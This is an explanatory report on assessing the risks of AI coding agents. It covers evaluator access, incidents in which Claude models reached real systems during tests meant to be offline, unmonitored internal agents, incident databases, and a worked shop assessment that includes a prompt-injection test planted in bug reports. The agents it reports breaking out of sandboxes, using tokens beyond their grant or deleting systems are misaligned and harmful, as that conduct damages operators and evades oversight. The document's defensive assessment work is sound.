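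Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds the comparison with bank inspections too generous, because evaluators get their access at the company's discretion. Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence in a November METR report on how much AI speeds up its research, calling it proprietary. The objection is strong, because a bank can't end an inspection it finds inconvenient, while the published terms don't appear to stop Anthropic from ending an evaluation.

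Outside review can help a developer find incidents it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

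Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but the search could easily miss an agent that used a colleague's token on an internal system, because its transcript might contain no web address.

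A developer can also monitor only the agents it connects to its monitoring system. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the sections of the August report, one of which concerns "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" at Anthropic itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of a "rogue deployment" by agents the companies use internally. Firms that only buy assistants have nothing comparable, and usually have far fewer people to look for unregistered agents.

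### Incident databases

Public databases collect cases involving all kinds of firms, including those that do not publish risk reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to gather cases from the news.

An entry in an incident database is only as reliable as the report behind it. The AI Incident Database's entry on the gap in Copilot's audit log relies on Zack Korman's post alone. In the machine-written summary of OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal emails and authentication codes. Varonis had demonstrated the attack and Microsoft knew of no real one, but someone who reads only the summary could conclude that data had been stolen. The OECD labels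 such summaries as AI-generated, but a researcher counting a thousand downloaded entries is unlikely to read each one.

Counting is the main temptation with such databases, and it gives no rate. The number of entries in a year is roughly

entries = n × p × s

where n is the number of tasks that people gave to assistants, p the chance that a task ends in an incident and s the share of incidents that become public and reach the database. Suppose the entries rise from 10 to 20 in a year while use triples and s stays the same. The chance per task has then fallen by a third, although a chart of the entries would show the problem doubling. If s had halved as well, because newspapers had lost interest in deleted databases, p would have risen by a third.

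Nobody outside the vendors knows n, and s probably varies widely with who suffers the damage. The PocketOS case became public because its founder wrote a widely read post, and the Amazon case because employees spoke to a newspaper. A large company that restores a deleted system from its backups has strong reasons to keep quiet. Data leaks are even less likely to become public, since a company may never notice them.

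The databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent may search a laptop for a token, and an assessor can then look for tokens on the company's own laptops.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a web shop has twelve developers who run a coding assistant on their laptops. Customers report bugs through a public form, and the assistant reads each report, finds the bug and pushes a fix to GitHub. Marta, the head of engineering, wants to know how risky this is. A vulnerability scanner has found nothing, because no component has a known flaw.

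The assessor first works out what the assistant can actually do. She opens a terminal on a developer's laptop, as the assistant would, and searches for every login and token within reach, rather than relying on the settings page, which shows one GitHub connection. She then checks what each login or token can do and compares them by applying Parkinson and colleagues' weights to each resource: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.

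| Access found | Resources | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's GitHub login | 12 repositories | Read, write | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| Saved cloud login | 4 test systems | Read, write, administer | 4 × 13 = 52 |
| Old release token in a settings file | The live shop | Read, write, administer | 1 × 13 = 13 |
| Total | | | 113 |

To repair a fault, the assistant needs to read and write one repository, which has a weight of 4. The remaining 109 of the total weight of 113 is excess privilege. Marta can use the total to check whether things improve, but it is a poor guide to what to fix first, because the release token accounts for only 13 of the 113 and is the only item that can take the shop offline. Parkinson and colleagues describe such a weight as a way to order alternatives, not as an estimate of loss.

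Her evidence on this point is good for the laptop she searched, but weaker for the other eleven laptops and for shared systems such as the team's chat, where someone may have posted a password.

Next she considers exposure to outside text. Anybody can fill in the public form, so every task starts with text written by a stranger. The assistant can also reach private code and change things outside the laptop, so it has all three properties that an agent should not combine under Meta's Rule of Two. To test whether this is a problem in practice, she plants a harmless instruction in 50 test reports to create an empty file with a certain name, and the assistant never follows it.

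That result is less reassuring than it looks. If the true chance per report were as high as 5.8%, there would still be a 5% probability of seeing no success in 50 attempts, since 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. An attacker can send many reports. At 5.8%, at least one of 20 would work with a probability of

1 − 0.942²⁰ ≈ 70%

if the attempts were independent. The real chance may be far lower, and with a recent model it probably is. But Marta wrote only one kind of instruction, and an attacker would try others. She can say that the assistant is exposed, and that she has no evidence of an easy attack.

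For reversibility, she goes through what the assistant could do and tries to undo it on a test system.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Marta's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Push faulty code | Yes, within minutes | She reverted a test change |
| Delete a test system | Yes, in about a day | A developer rebuilt one last year |
| Release a broken version of the shop | Yes, but customers notice | She restored the previous version on a copy |
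| Delete the live database | Unknown | The provider promises daily backups, and nobody has ever restored one |
| Send customer data to an outsider | No | None needed |

The fourth row is the most useful result of the assessment. PocketOS learned only after the deletion that its recent backups seemed to be gone too. Marta can test hers before anything is deleted by restoring last night's backup to an empty machine.

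To test attribution, she has the assistant push a small change from a developer's laptop, then asks a colleague who doesn't know this to work out who made it. The colleague checks GitHub's log and names the developer. One trial is enough, because the log has no field for recording an assistant's involvement. The only record of the assistant's part is its session history on the laptop, which the developer could delete. If a repair contained something malicious, the company could not show whether the developer, the assistant or whoever wrote a customer report was behind it.

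Marta first checks that no automated job still depends on the release token, then revokes it, which takes a minute. She then moves the assistant into a sandbox with its own token, which covers only the shop's main repository. This lowers the weight from 113 to 4, and the assistant's changes now appear under its own name. She expects complaints, because a developer has to widen the token whenever a fault lies in another repository.

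The assistant is still exposed to outside text because its job is to read the reports. She could have one session summarise each report and a second session, without access to the report, write the repair. But a summary can repeat an instruction planted in the report, so a developer would have to describe the fault in their own words before the second session starts. For now, she requires a second developer to review every repair before its release, so the shop depends on how carefully that person reads.

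The assessment is valid only for the set-up she examined. If a developer later logs in to the cloud provider inside the sandbox or connects a new MCP server, the assistant gains access that is missing from her tables, and she will find it only by repeating the search.
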